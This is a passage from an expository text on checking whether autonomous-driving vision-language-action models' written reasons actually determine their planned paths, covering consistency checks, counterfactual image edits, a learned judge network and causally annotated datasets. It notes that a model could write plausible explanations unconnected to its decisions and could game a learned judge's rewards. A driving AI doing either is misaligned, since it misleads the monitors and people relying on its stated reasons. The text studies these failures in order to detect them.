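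### Driving models that output no labels

Some newer driving systems have no separate detector and instead use an end-to-end model that turns camera images directly into a planned path. Such a model may output no boxes or labels for a requirement to constrain. A monitor can still check the path against traffic rules if a simulator, a set of annotations or a second perception system supplies the positions of other road users.

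Some end-to-end models, called vision-language-action models, also write out reasons before they produce a path. A model might write that a fallen tree blocks the lane, that the next lane is clear and that it will therefore change lanes. These sentences resemble labels, and software can check whether they fit together. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, check five links:

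- from the image to the description of the scene
- from the description to the justification
- from the justification to the decision
- from the decision to the path
- from the justification directly to the path

They define an answer's consistency as the product of five values, one per link, each 1 if the link holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a single broken link makes the whole answer inconsistent. If each link held 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 77% of answers would be consistent.

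Foutter and colleagues prove that if the stated reasons determine the path, a perfect check would find every answer consistent. An inconsistent answer is therefore evidence that the stated reasons didn't determine the path. A consistent answer doesn't show that they did, because a model could choose its path in some other way and write a plausible explanation alongside it. ROAD-R's clauses have the same limitation.

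Foutter and colleagues also examined Alpamayo, a driving model from Nvidia, on 200 scenes. An annotator compared the reasons the model gave before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards better driving. After this training, the model's paths were often closer to the human driver's even when its reasons were no better or had become worse. This suggests that the path doesn't depend reliably on the reasons. However, the scenes were split into many categories with few in each, and the researchers call the link inconclusive.

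A more direct test is to change the scene. If the model changes lanes because of the fallen tree, removing the tree from the image should make it drive straight. Foutter and colleagues used image-editing software to create pairs of original and edited images. They also trained a second network, Pinocchio, to judge the links, and rewarded a driving model for consistent answers. The resulting model responded to rare altered scenes 1.6 times as well as a leading model. But Pinocchio is also a learned network, so a driving model could learn to earn its rewards without becoming more faithful.

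In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that training a driving model on explanations of drivers' decisions improved its planning, even when they switched off its written output. They collected 20,000 20-second clips of difficult driving. Language models drafted the explanations, and people checked them. Before correction, the checkers agreed with 85% of the explanations and with 76% of the labels on how risky other actions would have been. A model run without written output may drive better, but a monitor would have no explanations to check.

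The explanations are also reconstructions, drafted by a language model that had access to the path the car later took. Huang and colleagues don't claim to have recovered what the driver was thinking.

### Timed labels with causes

Checking whether a model's reasons are true of the scene requires a record of the correct reasons. *ROAD* and *ROAD-Waymo* label each road user's actions frame by frame, but not their causes. *CASCADE* (Schmalfuss, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026) adds the causes. Its annotators labelled 2,066 clips with 8,600 timed actions and 3,700 causal links, without help from a language model. A chain of links might record that the car stopped because a van stopped, and that the van stopped because of a stop sign. Each 20-second clip took an expert between half an hour and two hours, which implies roughly 1,000 to 4,000 hours for the whole set.

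Because the annotations have a fixed structure, a program can score each part of a model's answer without using a second language model as a judge. Suppose the annotations give two causes for a stop, a red light and a pedestrian, and the model names the red light and a parked car. Its precision is 0.5 because one of the two causes it names is correct, and its recall is also 0.5 because it finds one of the two annotated causes. The program can also use the times to reject wrong explanations, such as one that attributes a stop at four seconds to a light that turned red at six.

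Timed labels also let researchers evaluate temporal formulas without a detector. For example, checking "after stopping for a red light, stay stopped until it is green" requires only the car's actions and the state of the light, and *CASCADE* records both. Its annotations also mark illegal actions, so researchers could compare a formula's results with human judgments.

These labels describe what happened in the recorded clips. If a model would have slowed down earlier than the recorded driver, later events might have been different, and the annotations don't contain the right explanation for its choice. Matching the recorded causes doesn't prove that the model used them. A model could correctly name the red light as the cause while its path depended only on the brake lights of the car in front. It might then fail to stop at a red light on an empty road. Editing the brake lights out of the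 image would test for this.
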